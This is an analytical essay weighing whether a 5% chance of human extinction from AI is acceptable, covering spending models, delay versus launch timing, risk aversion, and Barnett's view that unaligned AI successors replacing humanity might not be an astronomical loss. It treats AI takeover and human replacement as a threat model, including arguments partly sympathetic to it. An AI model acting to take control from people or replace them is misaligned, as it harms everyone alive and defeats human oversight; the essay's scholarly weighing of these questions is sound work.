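A planner who would accept a 5% risk rather than give up AI might still pay a great deal to reduce it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that someone will build the AI and asks how much to spend on reducing its risk. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, more than a year of US economic output per person. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of a year's output to limit a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

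In Jones's main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. Even someone who cared only about their own life should want society to spend 15.8% of its output on safety every year for ten years. With a 5% risk, the same formula gives spending of about 33% a year, which would leave a risk of about 2.8% (own arithmetic).

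Jones then tried ten million combinations of assumptions, with risks of up to 2%. The best level of spending on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of output. In a third of the combinations it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. Jones gave no weight to future generations in these calculations, so the results hold from the selfish and person-affecting standpoints. Including one future generation, the same size as the present population, raised the average to 18.4%.

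Growiec and Prettner's model justifies even larger sums. Even under logarithmic utility, their planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption, every year forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. For a 5% risk, the figure is about 65% (own arithmetic). They cite an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Jones found that spending at least 1% of output a year would be justified in about two-thirds of his combinations. For the United States alone, 1% of output is roughly $280 billion.

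## Counting future generations

Adding one future generation to Jones's calculations more than doubled the average amount worth spending on AI safety. If humanity survives as long as the Earth stays habitable, there could be tens of millions of future generations, and from the impartial standpoint they all count. When they are counted, a 5% risk can look reasonable compared with never building advanced AI but reckless compared with waiting ten years.

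### Killing 99% and killing everyone

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. With today's population, the first war would kill about 8.2 billion people, and the second would kill only 83 million more (own arithmetic).

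Parfit believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater". The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If its whole possible history were a single day, what has happened so far would take up less than a second. Only the first war would leave anyone alive to continue that history.

He expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the loss of all the happiness future people would have had. Others, who care little about the sum of happiness but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world, would regret that humanity's highest achievements would never happen.

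Jones's planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the death of 10% of the population, which Parfit would have rejected. But the best outcome in Parfit's comparison is ordinary peace, and the AI gamble could bring something better, so his comparison doesn't show that the gamble is wrong. To judge that, we still need to know how much better a transformed future would be.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

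*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many people could live if humanity spread beyond the Earth. Our local supercluster of galaxies contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once. Every century of delay in settling the supercluster therefore means about 10²³ fewer lives, or more than ten trillion a second. Bostrom also gives a much higher figure of 10²⁹ a second, which assumes computers could run simulated human minds.

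Bostrom concludes from this that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than developing technology quickly, even though delay also loses lives. Suppose the settled future would last a billion years and contain 10³⁰ lives. A ten-year delay would lose 10²² of them. Raising the risk of extinction by one percentage point would lose 10²⁸ on average, a million times as many (own arithmetic). Bostrom says that a one-point reduction in existential risk is worth a delay of more than ten million years. At that rate, removing the whole 5% risk would be worth a 50-million-year delay.

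The number of stars doesn't affect this exchange rate, because delay and extinction both waste the same stars. Only the length of the future matters, and David Thorstad has challenged the assumption that it will be long. According to Harris's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when the risk is lower. If humanity kept facing a 0.1% risk of extinction every year, even after building AI, it would last another 1,000 years on average. One percentage point of risk would then be worth ten years of delay instead of ten million (own arithmetic). Bostrom's figure holds only if humanity gets through a dangerous period and is very safe afterwards.

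### What humanity could do without AI

Living people have good reason to want AI soon, but if future people count equally, getting it sooner is worth very little. Reaching the same billion-year future 1,000 years earlier would justify an extra extinction risk of one ten-thousandth of a percentage point (own arithmetic). To justify a 5% risk, AI would have to make a good long future more likely, or make that future better.

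The rescue argument compares humanity's chances of survival with and without AI. We can compare the chances of a vast and good future in the same way, supposing that any other future is worth very little next to it. If successful AI guaranteed a vast and good future, the gamble would be better than never building AI whenever humanity's chance of reaching that future without AI was below 95%. If people could still ruin things afterwards, so that successful AI gave only an 80% chance of such a future, the threshold would be 76%.

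It is hard to be confident that humanity's chance without AI is that high. To have a 95% chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need an average extinction risk below about one in 19 billion a year (own arithmetic). Growiec and Prettner estimate that natural dangers alone would end humanity after a few hundred thousand years or more, far short of a billion. But people could develop ways to deflect asteroids or settle other planets more slowly without AI, and they would have thousands of years to do so. Someone who gives humanity a 70% chance of lasting a billion years without AI should probably accept the gamble over a permanent ban, while someone who gives it 97% should refuse.

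In his 2003 paper, Bostrom defines existential risk to include anything that permanently and drastically limits what humanity could become. By this definition, a permanent ban on advanced AI would be an existential catastrophe if advanced AI were the only way to reach a vast future.

### Ten more years

The gamble is much harder to defend if people can wait. Suppose all other dangers together carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and ten years of safety work would cut the risk from AI from 5% to 3%. Humanity would have a 99% chance of surviving the wait and then a 97% chance of surviving the launch, or about 96% overall, compared with 95% if it launched AI today. Waiting ten years would therefore improve the chance of survival by only about one percentage point, but by Bostrom's estimate a gain of that size would justify a delay of ten million years.

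Launching today would be as good as waiting ten years if the risk from other dangers were about 0.21% a year, or if ten years of work lowered the risk from AI only to 4% (this report's calculation).

Damon Binder turned this comparison into a general model in 2021. As Bostrom summarises it, the best time to launch comes when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background risk. Let λ be the yearly chance of extinction from everything except AI, with p and r again standing for the current risk from AI and the rate at which safety work reduces it. Waiting a little longer makes a good future more likely as long as

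p × r > λ × (1 − p).

The left side is how much the risk from AI falls in a year. The right side is the chance that something else kills everyone in that year, multiplied by the chance that AI would have gone well. Solving for p shows that humanity should launch once the risk from AI has fallen to λ / (λ + r).

The table gives the results for an AI risk that starts at 5% (calculated here from the model).

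| Yearly extinction risk from other causes | Yearly cut in AI risk that makes waiting worthwhile | AI risk at which to launch, if it falls 10% a year | Best delay, if it falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 38 years |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 16 years |
| 0.18% | 3.4% | 1.7% | 10 years |
| 0.5% | 9% | 4.5% | 11 months |
| 1% | 17% | 8.7% | None |

The model can therefore justify a risk of a few per cent only if other dangers are severe or safety work is slow. At a background risk of 0.1%, waiting 16 years would raise humanity's chance of a good future from 95% to about 97.5%.

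Estimates of the background risk vary widely. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022), Richard Pettigrew uses a 1% chance of extinction in the next century, which he calls conservative, and cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in six. These correspond to about 0.01% and 0.18% a year. Ord's figure overstates the background risk because it includes the risk from AI, but it would still favour waiting if safety work cut the risk from AI by more than 3.4% a year, which is a low threshold.

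However, *Differential technological development* describes a simple model in which faster AI progress could easily reduce humanity's total exposure to the most extreme risks, because the world would spend less time facing the other risks without AI's help. The model is based on an old survey of attendees at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, but the argument still holds for anyone who thinks engineered pandemics or future weapons carry a risk of 0.5% a year or more.

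*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) recommends reducing every source of existential risk. In Binder's model, doing so also makes waiting for safer AI less dangerous.

The model's results are more worrying when decision-makers care mainly about their own survival. A government that fears a 1% yearly chance of destruction in a nuclear war might launch AI at an 8.7% risk of extinction, even though humanity should wait until the risk falls below 1%. A new safety technique that cut the risk from 12% to 8% could then make extinction more likely, because the government would launch now instead of waiting until the risk was much lower.

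Discounting the future has a similar effect. If life after the launch would be vastly better than life before it, a discount rate acts like a higher λ, because it reduces the value of a future that arrives later. In the ten-year example, a rate of just 0.11% a year would be enough to favor launching today (own arithmetic). The impartial standpoint rules out this discounting.

### The 55-year-old's choice

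*Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic agents* describes a 55-year-old who might prefer a 50% risk now to a 1% risk in 70 years. The 50% risk would also apply to "quadrillions upon quadrillions" of future lives. The table adds the option of a launch at 5% risk. It uses Bostrom's 1,400 years for a successful outcome and a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes (own arithmetic).

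| | Launch now at 50% risk | Launch now at 5% risk | Launch in 70 years at 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years the 55-year-old can expect | 700 | 1,330 | 15 to 50 |
| Humanity's chance of a transformed future | 50% | 95% | 92% |

At a 50% risk of extinction from AI, the 55-year-old gains centuries of expected life, while humanity's chance of a transformed future falls from 92% to 50%. Someone who counts all generations should accept those odds only if the risk from other dangers is nearly 1% a year or higher.

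At a 5% risk, launching now is better than waiting 70 years from both standpoints, because the other dangers would add up to nearly 7% in that time. The two standpoints still lead to different answers about shorter delays. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best delay is 16 years for humanity and about two for a 55-year-old with a 0.5% yearly chance of dying (own arithmetic). Bostrom anticipated this conflict in a 2003 paper, where he wrote that anyone who counts only existing people has to weigh the danger of extinction against the danger that those people will die of old age first.

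### People who may never exist

All of this assumes that the absence of future generations would be a loss. One can object that people who are never born have no interests, so extinction does them no harm.

Parfit begins his reply with a case from his essay *The Further Future*, in which a community chooses between two energy policies that are both safe for at least two centuries. The Risky Policy gives people a somewhat higher standard of living during that time, but then causes a catastrophe that kills and injures thousands. The choice of policy also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after two centuries the victims are people who would never have been born under the safer policy. If their lives were worth living, the Risky Policy was not worse for any of them.

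In a later talk, Parfit said that any principle implying that such a choice could not be wrong was clearly false. He held what he called the No-Difference view, that killing future people was just as bad when it was worse for no one. In his book, he remarked that officials deciding on nuclear energy should, if possible, never hear about the problem, because they would be more likely to choose well if they wrongly believed that the victims would otherwise have been better off.

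This is a good reply to anyone who gives no weight to people not yet born, but it is less convincing as a defence of Parfit's view of extinction. The Risky Policy has victims who live and suffer, while extinction would prevent future people from existing. We could consistently believe that we must not endanger whoever comes after us, but that we have no duty to ensure that future people exist.

If we add up everyone's happiness, we have to prefer an enormous population with lives barely worth living to a smaller one in which everyone flourishes. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. In 1984 he was still looking for a complete theory, which he called "Theory X", that would avoid it and also explain what was wrong with the Risky Policy.

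As a middle position, a commenter on the forum post suggests counting only one future generation, because people are very bad at predicting anything more than about 20 years ahead. Adding one future generation of the same size would lower the yearly cut in a 5% risk needed to justify a delay from about 12% to about 6% (own arithmetic). Poor foresight is a weak reason to stop at one generation, because we can predict that extinction now would leave nobody alive in 1,000 years, even if we can't predict how people would otherwise live then.

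### Vast numbers and tiny chances

Even if each future person counts for very little, future people can still outweigh the present generation because there may be so many of them. If 10³⁰ future lives are at stake and each counts for a billionth as much as a life today, together they still have over 100 billion times as much weight as the present generation (own arithmetic).

Multiplying such large numbers by tiny probabilities can justify almost anything. On Bostrom's figures, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than a millionth of a percentage point, a reduction too small for anyone to measure. The same reasoning can also support reckless gambles. Someone who believes that humanity would otherwise stay on Earth, and that AI has a one-in-a-million chance of taking it to other stars, should accept a 99.99999% risk of extinction (own arithmetic).

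Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. A well-known example is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands your wallet in return for an enormous reward that he almost certainly can't deliver. Freitas-Groff (2023) argues in *AI Reference Classes* that the danger from AI is not such a case. He compares AI with broader classes of events and gets a starting probability between 5% and 60% that AI will come to control the resources humans control today. In the ten-year example, the gain from waiting is a full percentage point, which isn't tiny either, so we can ignore all tiny probabilities and still prefer to wait. But the objection undermines arguments for the gamble that depend on a remote chance of filling the galaxies.

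Another way to avoid fanaticism is to put an upper limit on how good any future can be. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who live happily and freely, at peace and without environmental destruction. It seems absurd to give up a guaranteed world like this for a 0.1% chance of a better one and a 99.9% risk of extinction. If the common-sense utopia is close to the limit, the case for the gamble depends on whether people could build something like it without AI. If they almost certainly could, a 5% risk is too high.

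Suffering, however, doesn't seem to have a similar limit. The essay points out that a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. If goodness has a limit near the common-sense utopia and badness has none, even a one-in-10²² chance of filling the accessible universe with misery could outweigh everything good about survival. The essay treats this as a serious problem for the view.

### When caution favours extinction

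Pettigrew reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He accepts for the sake of argument that only the total of human happiness and suffering matters, but denies that we must choose the option with the highest average. He uses the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, in which a cautious person gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. A chance w of winning a prize V, and otherwise nothing, is worth R(w) × V, where R(w) can be wᵏ. This is the ordinary average when k is 1, and a higher k represents a more cautious person.

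Pettigrew's example is a birdwatcher choosing between a trip on which she is certain to see 49 new species and one with an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second trip has a slightly higher average, but choosing the first seems quite reasonable. With k at 1.5, the second trip is worth about the same as seeing 35 species for certain. Pettigrew considers this only moderately risk-averse.

He then applies the theory to four possible futures. The last column shows the weight each one gets when k is 1.5, calculated here from his formula.

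| Future | Value | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or short and happy | 10¹¹ | About 99% | About 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

In an ordinary average, the long happy future outweighs the long miserable one because it is 100 times as likely. With the new weights, misery counts nearly five times as much as happiness. A moderately cautious person should therefore support an imaginary Quiet End Foundation, which works for a painless end to humanity, over a Happy Future Fund, which tries to prevent extinction. Pettigrew doesn't endorse this conclusion. He expects many readers to take it as proof that something is wrong with the longtermist's values or with judging acts only by their outcomes, but he remains agnostic.

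The conclusion holds whatever probability he gives to near-term extinction, but it does depend on what we value. If great art and science made the long happy future more than 2.5 times as good, without making the miserable one worse, the same person should support survival. The argument might therefore not apply to people who share Parfit's concern for the highest human achievements. But a slightly more cautious person, with k at 1.6, would still prefer the Quiet End Foundation even if these achievements made the happy future eight times as good.

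The result also depends on the low probability Pettigrew assigns to the long happy future. If that probability were above about one in 10,000, and misery were still 100 times less likely, the person with k = 1.5 should choose the Happy Future Fund. At k = 2, the threshold is about one in 100 (own arithmetic). The good outcome in the AI gamble has a 95% chance, so his conclusion doesn't apply there.

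Buchak's weighting makes little difference to the gamble itself. With k at 1.5, the transformed future has to be 8% better than the future without AI, rather than 5% without the weighting. If one of the 95 percentage points were a chance of a long miserable future, as bad as the transformed future is good, the transformed future would have to be 12% better. The weighting also has no effect on the choice between launching now and waiting if the only possible outcomes are extinction and the same transformed future, because a 96% chance of that future is better than a 95% chance however cautious a person is (own arithmetic).

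Pettigrew also considers whose caution should count. Eight climbers are roped together below a dangerous section, and the leader must decide whether to go on without being able to consult the others first. They all value the summit and fear injury equally, but three are too cautious to continue and five would go on. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because anyone whose decision could seriously harm others should give extra weight to the most cautious among them. Applied to the AI gamble, this means using a higher k. But even if the transformed future were only twice as good as the future without AI, k would have to be above 13 to justify refusing a 5% risk. A birdwatcher that cautious would give up a 50% chance of seeing 100 new species to be sure of seeing one (own arithmetic).

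### Surviving is not enough

Under Bostrom's *Maxipok* rule of thumb, anyone who wants to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against the rule, even for people who care above all about the distant future.

Its main example is a choice about world government. Small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone, and a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. But it would also be more authoritarian and less diverse, making the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasts. Maxipok favours the government. Let P be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and K the average value of the future if we do. The effect of any action is then

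(new P − old P) × old K + new P × (new K − old K).

If the future without the government has a value of 1, the government adds 0.01 by preventing extinction and subtracts 0.05 by making the future worse, so it is a bad choice overall.

Maxipok would be a reliable guide if nearly all futures were either excellent or almost worthless. Bostrom has suggested that many good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible path. The essay argues in response that an immortal dictator could learn what was right and not care, or could avoid finding out. Groups with different values might also divide space among themselves, so that only part of it was used well. The future could then be anywhere between worthless and ideal, depending on who held power when the important decisions were made.

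This makes the case for delay less certain. In the ten-year example, waiting raises the chance of survival by one percentage point. If governments could enforce the delay only with powers that made the whole future more than 1.1% worse, waiting would do more harm than good (own arithmetic).

But a delay could also make the future better. The essay lists postponing AGI as one possible way to give people more time to think before making irreversible choices, such as who controls AI and how to divide up space.

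## Whether AI successors would make up for the loss of humanity

The calculations about future generations gave extinction a value of zero, which assumes that nothing good could follow it. That is fair for an asteroid strike that leaves the Earth lifeless. But an AI capable of killing everyone might survive us and eventually fill the galaxies with minds it creates. If those minds had good lives, someone who counts all beings equally would consider the loss much smaller than Bostrom's figures for wasted stars suggest.

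### A catastrophe of replacement

Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, asks how much value there would be in a world controlled by AI systems that do not share human preferences. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, calls a takeover by such systems a "catastrophe of replacement". He accepts that it would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but denies that it would be a disaster on an astronomical scale.

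He argues that AIs able to destroy us would probably go on to build a civilisation and spread through space. He also thinks they could well be conscious, or at least have preferences that matter morally. A utilitarian who wants as much wellbeing as possible, regardless of who has it, then has no basic reason to prefer a human future to an AI one. Finally, he thinks it is not clear that AIs would make worse use of the universe than humans would. If all this is right, Bostrom's argument for putting safety far ahead of speed works for asteroids but not for AI.

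Barnett suspects that many people who use the argument to defend delaying AI really hold a form of the species-relative standpoint that he calls "human species preservationism". He says that someone with this view would delay a cure for ageing by 100 years, causing billions of early deaths, to make human extinction one percentage point less likely.

But an impartial person might make the same trade. If AIs had no experiences, their takeover would waste the stars' resources just as an asteroid that killed everyone would, and on Bostrom's figures, reducing that risk by one percentage point is worth ten million years of delay. Barnett's charge therefore applies only to people who think AI lives would be roughly as good as human ones and still want to wait. His stronger point is that people who expect an AI future to be worthless should argue for that view instead of assuming it.

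### How much of the 5% is left

Let s be the value of a future run by AI successors, as a share of the value of a good human future. From the impartial standpoint, a 5% risk of extinction means an expected loss of 5% × (1 − s) of the value of a good human future. If the AI future would be worth 80% as much, the expected loss is only 1%.

The table uses this smaller loss in the earlier formulas to show how much better the transformed future has to be than the future without AI. It also shows the best delay if safety work cuts the risk from AI by 10% a year and other dangers have a 0.1% chance per year of ending all intelligent life (own arithmetic).

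| Value of the AI future (s) | Impartial loss from a 5% risk | Improvement needed to justify the gamble | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (mostly misery) | 7.5% | 8.1% | 20 years |
| 0 | 5% | 5.3% | 16 years |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 2.6% | 9 years |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 0.5% | None |
| 1 | None | None | None |

If s were above 1, an impartial person would count human extinction as an improvement, apart from the deaths it involved.

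The case for hurrying is weaker if other dangers are small. In a forum comment, Barnett puts the chance that all Earth-originating intelligent life will die out this century at around 1%, or roughly 0.01% a year. At that rate, the best delay is still 16 years if the AI future is worth 90% as much as ours (own arithmetic). So to reject a long delay from the impartial standpoint, he needs either s to be very close to 1 or safety work to achieve little during the delay. He believes the second, arguing that people made cars and planes safer by using them widely and fixing what went wrong, and he expects the same of AI.

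Extinction would kill everyone alive today whatever the value of s, so Barnett counts their deaths separately from the value of the long-run future. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. He says nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die during the ten-year delay. At today's death rate the number would be closer to 620 million, which is still more than seven times the 83 million expected deaths that the delay would prevent.

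### Whether anyone would be there

Much of the argument depends on whether AI successors would have experiences. Barnett writes in his 2024 essay that he suspects consciousness arises naturally in any sufficiently complex mind. His example is the octopus, which many people believe is conscious. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a primitive flatworm that lived before the Cambrian explosion about 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved at least twice, it is probably not a rare accident.

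He adds that most theories of consciousness don't involve anything unique to biology. According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its specialised parts at once. A computer could be organised in the same way.

The octopus is weaker evidence than it looks, because octopuses and humans both have neurons and bodies they must feed and protect. Their similarity may be evidence of what evolution produces in animals, but not of what engineers will produce with computer chips. Barnett replies that AIs trained to act in complex physical environments might face similar pressures. One of his readers raised a more basic doubt, noting that some people think of intelligence as the ability to steer the world towards a goal, and see joy, curiosity and consciousness as separate features that human minds happen to have. On this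 view, an AI could be far better than us at achieving its goals and still feel nothing.

Bostrom has called a future of technological marvels with nobody to enjoy them a "Disneyland without children". Barnett thinks this worry is confused, because it assumes that biological tissue has a special quality that computers can never reproduce. But someone can believe that conscious computers are possible and still doubt that the AIs that replaced us would be conscious. If an AI future would be as good as ours with conscious AIs and worthless without them, a 60% chance that the AIs are conscious makes s equal to 0.6, and the impartial loss from the gamble is 2% (5% × 0.4).

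The AI also might not outlast us. Toby Tremlett, a commenter on the 2026 essay, pointed out that people might use AI to make biological weapons before any AI could maintain itself. If those weapons killed everyone, the power stations would fail and the machines would stop. A one in five chance of this would lower s from 0.6 to 0.48 and raise the loss to 2.6% (own arithmetic).

Some utilitarians care about satisfying preferences rather than producing good experiences, and Barnett says that for them it should matter much less whether AIs are conscious. But these utilitarians would need to explain which AI goals count as preferences, since a thermostat acts to keep a room at 20°C and hardly anyone thinks we wrong it by opening a window.

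### What the successors would want

Barnett thinks the standard image of a dangerous AI, a machine that turns everything into paperclips, is misleading in two ways. First, AIs learn largely from human writing, so they will probably absorb many human ideas about what is worth having, even if they don't share our exact preferences. Second, a strange goal can still bring satisfaction to whoever achieves it. He doesn't think a person's desire for a luxury watch is much worthier than an AI's desire for a paperclip, and in both cases someone may be glad to get what they wanted.

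The researcher Paul Christiano is less hopeful. In a passage Barnett quotes, he says that people who feel warmly towards AI descendants are comparing them to our children, but that we could just as well compare them to the companies we create. He gives the example of an automated PepsiCo, which might spread through the universe pursuing its own version of profit.

Other readers worried about what the AIs would feel. One noted that AIs would probably spend far more time producing things than enjoying them, and that fear and stress might be useful to a working mind. Another, Dylan Richardson, thought Barnett was too confident that AIs would have minds like ours. They might have only brief bursts of experience, or be in agony until they received approval. These possibilities are hard to assign probabilities to, but they lower s, and some would make it negative.

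If the gamble fails, the successors will be AIs that killed eight billion people who wanted to live. An AI that gives no weight to our suffering may give none to the suffering of the minds it creates to work for it. This is a reason to expect worse from these AIs than from AIs in general, though not a decisive one, because humans have treated other animals badly and still built a civilisation in which many people live well.

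### Whether humans would do better

Even a mediocre AI future could compare well with a human one if humans would waste the universe's resources. Barnett points out that very few people are total utilitarians. Apart from having children, which they are doing less and less, their most common reason for creating conscious creatures is to use them, for example for meat. He expects humans with obedient AI to spend most of their resources on their own comfort. Whether the AIs they used were conscious would then depend mainly on whether conscious or unconscious AIs were cheaper, as it would in a world that AIs controlled.

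A commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* is more optimistic about people. He thinks that humans who reflect carefully on their values may reach conclusions similar to his own, but sees less reason to expect this of AIs. Very rich people already devote a large part of their wealth to what they claim is altruism, and he guesses that this share will grow. If even a small fraction of people used their resources to create as much wellbeing as possible, they might produce most of the value in a human future.

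Another commenter argued that keeping humans in charge preserves our options. If we later learn that AI minds live wonderful lives, we can still create them, but AIs that have killed us are unlikely to bring us back. Barnett answered that this argument privileges human values for no good reason. In his view, we are only choosing how to be replaced, because the next generation of humans will take our place if AI doesn't.

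The argument about options is stronger than he allows. Suppose the AI future is equally likely to be worth nothing or twice as much as a good human future. On average s is 1, so an impartial person seems to lose nothing by taking the gamble. But if humans survived, learned which was true and created AI successors only if the successors' lives would be good, the human future would be worth 1.5 on average. Extinction would then mean losing 0.5 on average, and a 5% risk of that is an expected loss of 2.5% of the value of a good human future. If people would make the right choice only one time in five, the expected loss would still be 0.5% (own arithmetic). To accept this, we only need to think that humans would sometimes act on what they learned, not that human values are special.

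Matthew Adelstein, a philosophy blogger, has even less faith in present human values than Barnett. In Forethought's *Should we hand off the most important*, he argues that locking in those values would be a catastrophe on a cosmic scale, and that handing major decisions to AI is the most likely route to a great future. But he means AIs that we have built to do moral philosophy and have reason to trust. He thinks that steering toward no particular future would be barely better than locking in our present values, so his argument supports taking care over which AIs we build and gives no reason to worry less about being replaced by whichever AIs happen to kill us.

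### One part in a billion

Barnett's 2026 essay treats the risk from AI as mainly a risk to the present generation. A commenter named Denkenberger objected that this holds only if an AI future would be worth almost exactly as much as a human one. If there could be as many future lives as Bostrom imagines, even a difference of one part in a billion would outweigh the lives of everyone now alive. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if the two futures were that close in value.

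Barnett answered that Denkenberger was assuming a takeover stopped now would leave humans in control for billions of years. If humans would lose control later anyway, stopping it would only delay the loss by a very short time on astronomical scales. Denkenberger replied that Barnett would have to be certain that humans would eventually lose control, because even with a 1% chance of keeping it, 1% of an astronomical difference is still astronomical.

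Denkenberger is right that the long-run stakes don't disappear. His argument shows that the difference between the two futures matters enormously, but it doesn't show that the human future is better. Vasco Grilo, another commenter, asked whether the dinosaurs would have argued that their extinction was bad, even though it may have helped make room for us.

In his forum comments, Barnett gives substantial weight both to people now alive and to all beings impartially. He thinks the first concern clearly favours faster AI and the second is inconclusive, so he follows the first. This is reasonable if the impartial considerations really do balance out. But many of the doubts above lower s, because AI successors might not survive, might feel nothing or might suffer. For s to average 1 despite these possibilities, there must also be a good chance that an AI future would be much better than a human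 one.

### Whose side are you on?

Someone who takes the species-relative standpoint can object to human extinction without settling any of this. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a special loyalty to humans in his lecture "The Human Prejudice". According to a description on the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, he said that critics who compare this loyalty to racism have "a deep misconception" and are trying to project human attitudes onto the universe.

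Williams argued that the universe has no point of view, so it is a mistake to say that, on some cosmic scale, humans matter more than other creatures or that everyone matters the same. Humans value things from within human life. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of university teaching notes, mentions his example of a burning building. If we hear that a human being is trapped inside, that fact alone gives us a reason to attempt a rescue.

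Williams's best-known example is close to the AI case. He imagines that wise and fair-minded aliens arrive on Earth, study us and conclude that this part of the universe will improve only if they remove us. A strict utilitarian who agreed with their calculations would have to help them. Williams thought the right question to ask such a person was "Which side are you on?"

The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer would call this prejudice. According to *Science and Speciesism*, he popularised the word "speciesism" for a bias in favour of one's own species and against others. In "Animal Liberation", an essay in The New York Review of Books, he warned against basing equality between people on the claim that they all have the same abilities, because the case for equality would then collapse if the claim turned out to be false. *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality* quotes his alternative, that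 equality is "a moral ideal, not a simple assertion of fact". Under this ideal, we should give similar interests similar weight, whoever has them. If a computer can suffer as much as a person, then by Singer's principle, its being made of silicon is no reason to discount its suffering.

Singer has also directly answered Williams's question about which side you are on. He noted that people ask this in wars and ethnic conflicts, often to make doubters feel like traitors.

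This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks loyalty settles the matter, because loyalty alone could equally excuse a person who cared only about their own nation. Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016) defends Williams against the objections that he underestimates how similar speciesism is to racism and that species membership is morally arbitrary. Williams saw an important difference between speciesism and racism. Racists have usually felt a need to invent supporting facts, such as the supposed inferiority of their victims, whereas "she's a human being" seems to most people a complete reason for helping someone.

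That difference may only show that hardly anyone has challenged the human prejudice yet. A better defence is that special concern for one group doesn't require contempt for others. A mother may save her own child first and still think other children matter, but she may not torture them to make hers happier. Likewise, someone can grieve for humanity in a way they would not grieve for an unknown AI civilisation and still oppose cruelty to AIs.

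Delaying AI is not cruel to AIs. Singer's principle requires equal concern for similar interests, and an AI that nobody has built has no interests yet. One commenter in a forum debate on the subject compared humanity to a couple choosing between having a baby and buying a robot. Neither the baby nor the robot suffers by not existing, but the couple want a baby, and that is enough reason to have one. Only someone who takes the impartial standpoint can object on behalf of AIs that a delay might keep from existing.

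### What we value depends on who comes next

Samuel Scheffler defends the importance of humanity's survival without saying that humans matter more than other beings. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he uses "afterlife" to mean the continued existence of other people after one's own death. He asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal old age, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. In his second example, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone is infertile, a scenario that one of Bostrom's critics also imagined.

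Scheffler thinks many of our activities would then seem pointless. A scientist would have little reason to begin cancer research if a cure might take 50 years. People might also lose interest in writing novels, reforming institutions or keeping up traditions. Nothing in his examples shortens anyone's life. He therefore concludes that we depend on the future existence of strangers much more than we realise, and that in some ways we care about it more than about our own survival.

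His conclusion is partly a prediction about how people would feel, and he may overestimate their despair. People already know that the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, yet they still plant trees. But if he is even partly right, humanity's survival matters to people with no special interest in future generations for their own sake, because it is part of what makes their present work worth doing. That would give them a reason to set the penalty D above zero in the earlier formula for the gamble.

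AI successors could preserve some of what we value. An AI trained on human books might continue our mathematics and perhaps enjoy our music. But it would have no use for a cure for cancer, and families and religious communities would have no members left. Scheffler's argument therefore supports the view that AI successors would make up for some of the loss of humanity, but much less than all of it if they had killed everyone who took part in the traditions they inherit.

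Scheffler also argues that our values depend on having limited time, so a life that never had to end might lose much of its meaning. No one in the transformed future would be immortal, but someone who agrees with him should value a 1,400-year life less than Bostrom does.

### A 5% risk with and without successors

Suppose an AI future would be worth 90% as much as a good human one, and someone who takes the species-relative standpoint gives AI wellbeing a tenth of the weight of human wellbeing. A 5% risk of human extinction from AI then means an expected loss of 0.5% of the value of a good human future from the impartial standpoint, and about 4.6% from the species-relative one. If other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly risk and safety work cuts the risk from AI by 10% a year, someone impartial should launch at once, while someone who takes the species-relative standpoint should wait 15 years (own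 arithmetic).

The gap widens if the species-relative person also regards the end of humanity as a loss in itself. If they consider that loss ten times as bad as the future without AI is good, and give no credit to AI successors, the transformed future has to be 58% better than the future without AI to justify the risk, compared with only 0.5% better for the impartial person. Someone who cares especially about humanity can therefore reject a 5% risk that someone who counts every being equally would accept, even though both care about the next billion years.

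Barnett concludes in a 2024 essay that species preservationists should clearly favour delay if AI poses any non-negligible risk to humanity. This goes too far, since in Binder's model waiting can be riskier for humanity if other dangers are severe or safety work is slow.

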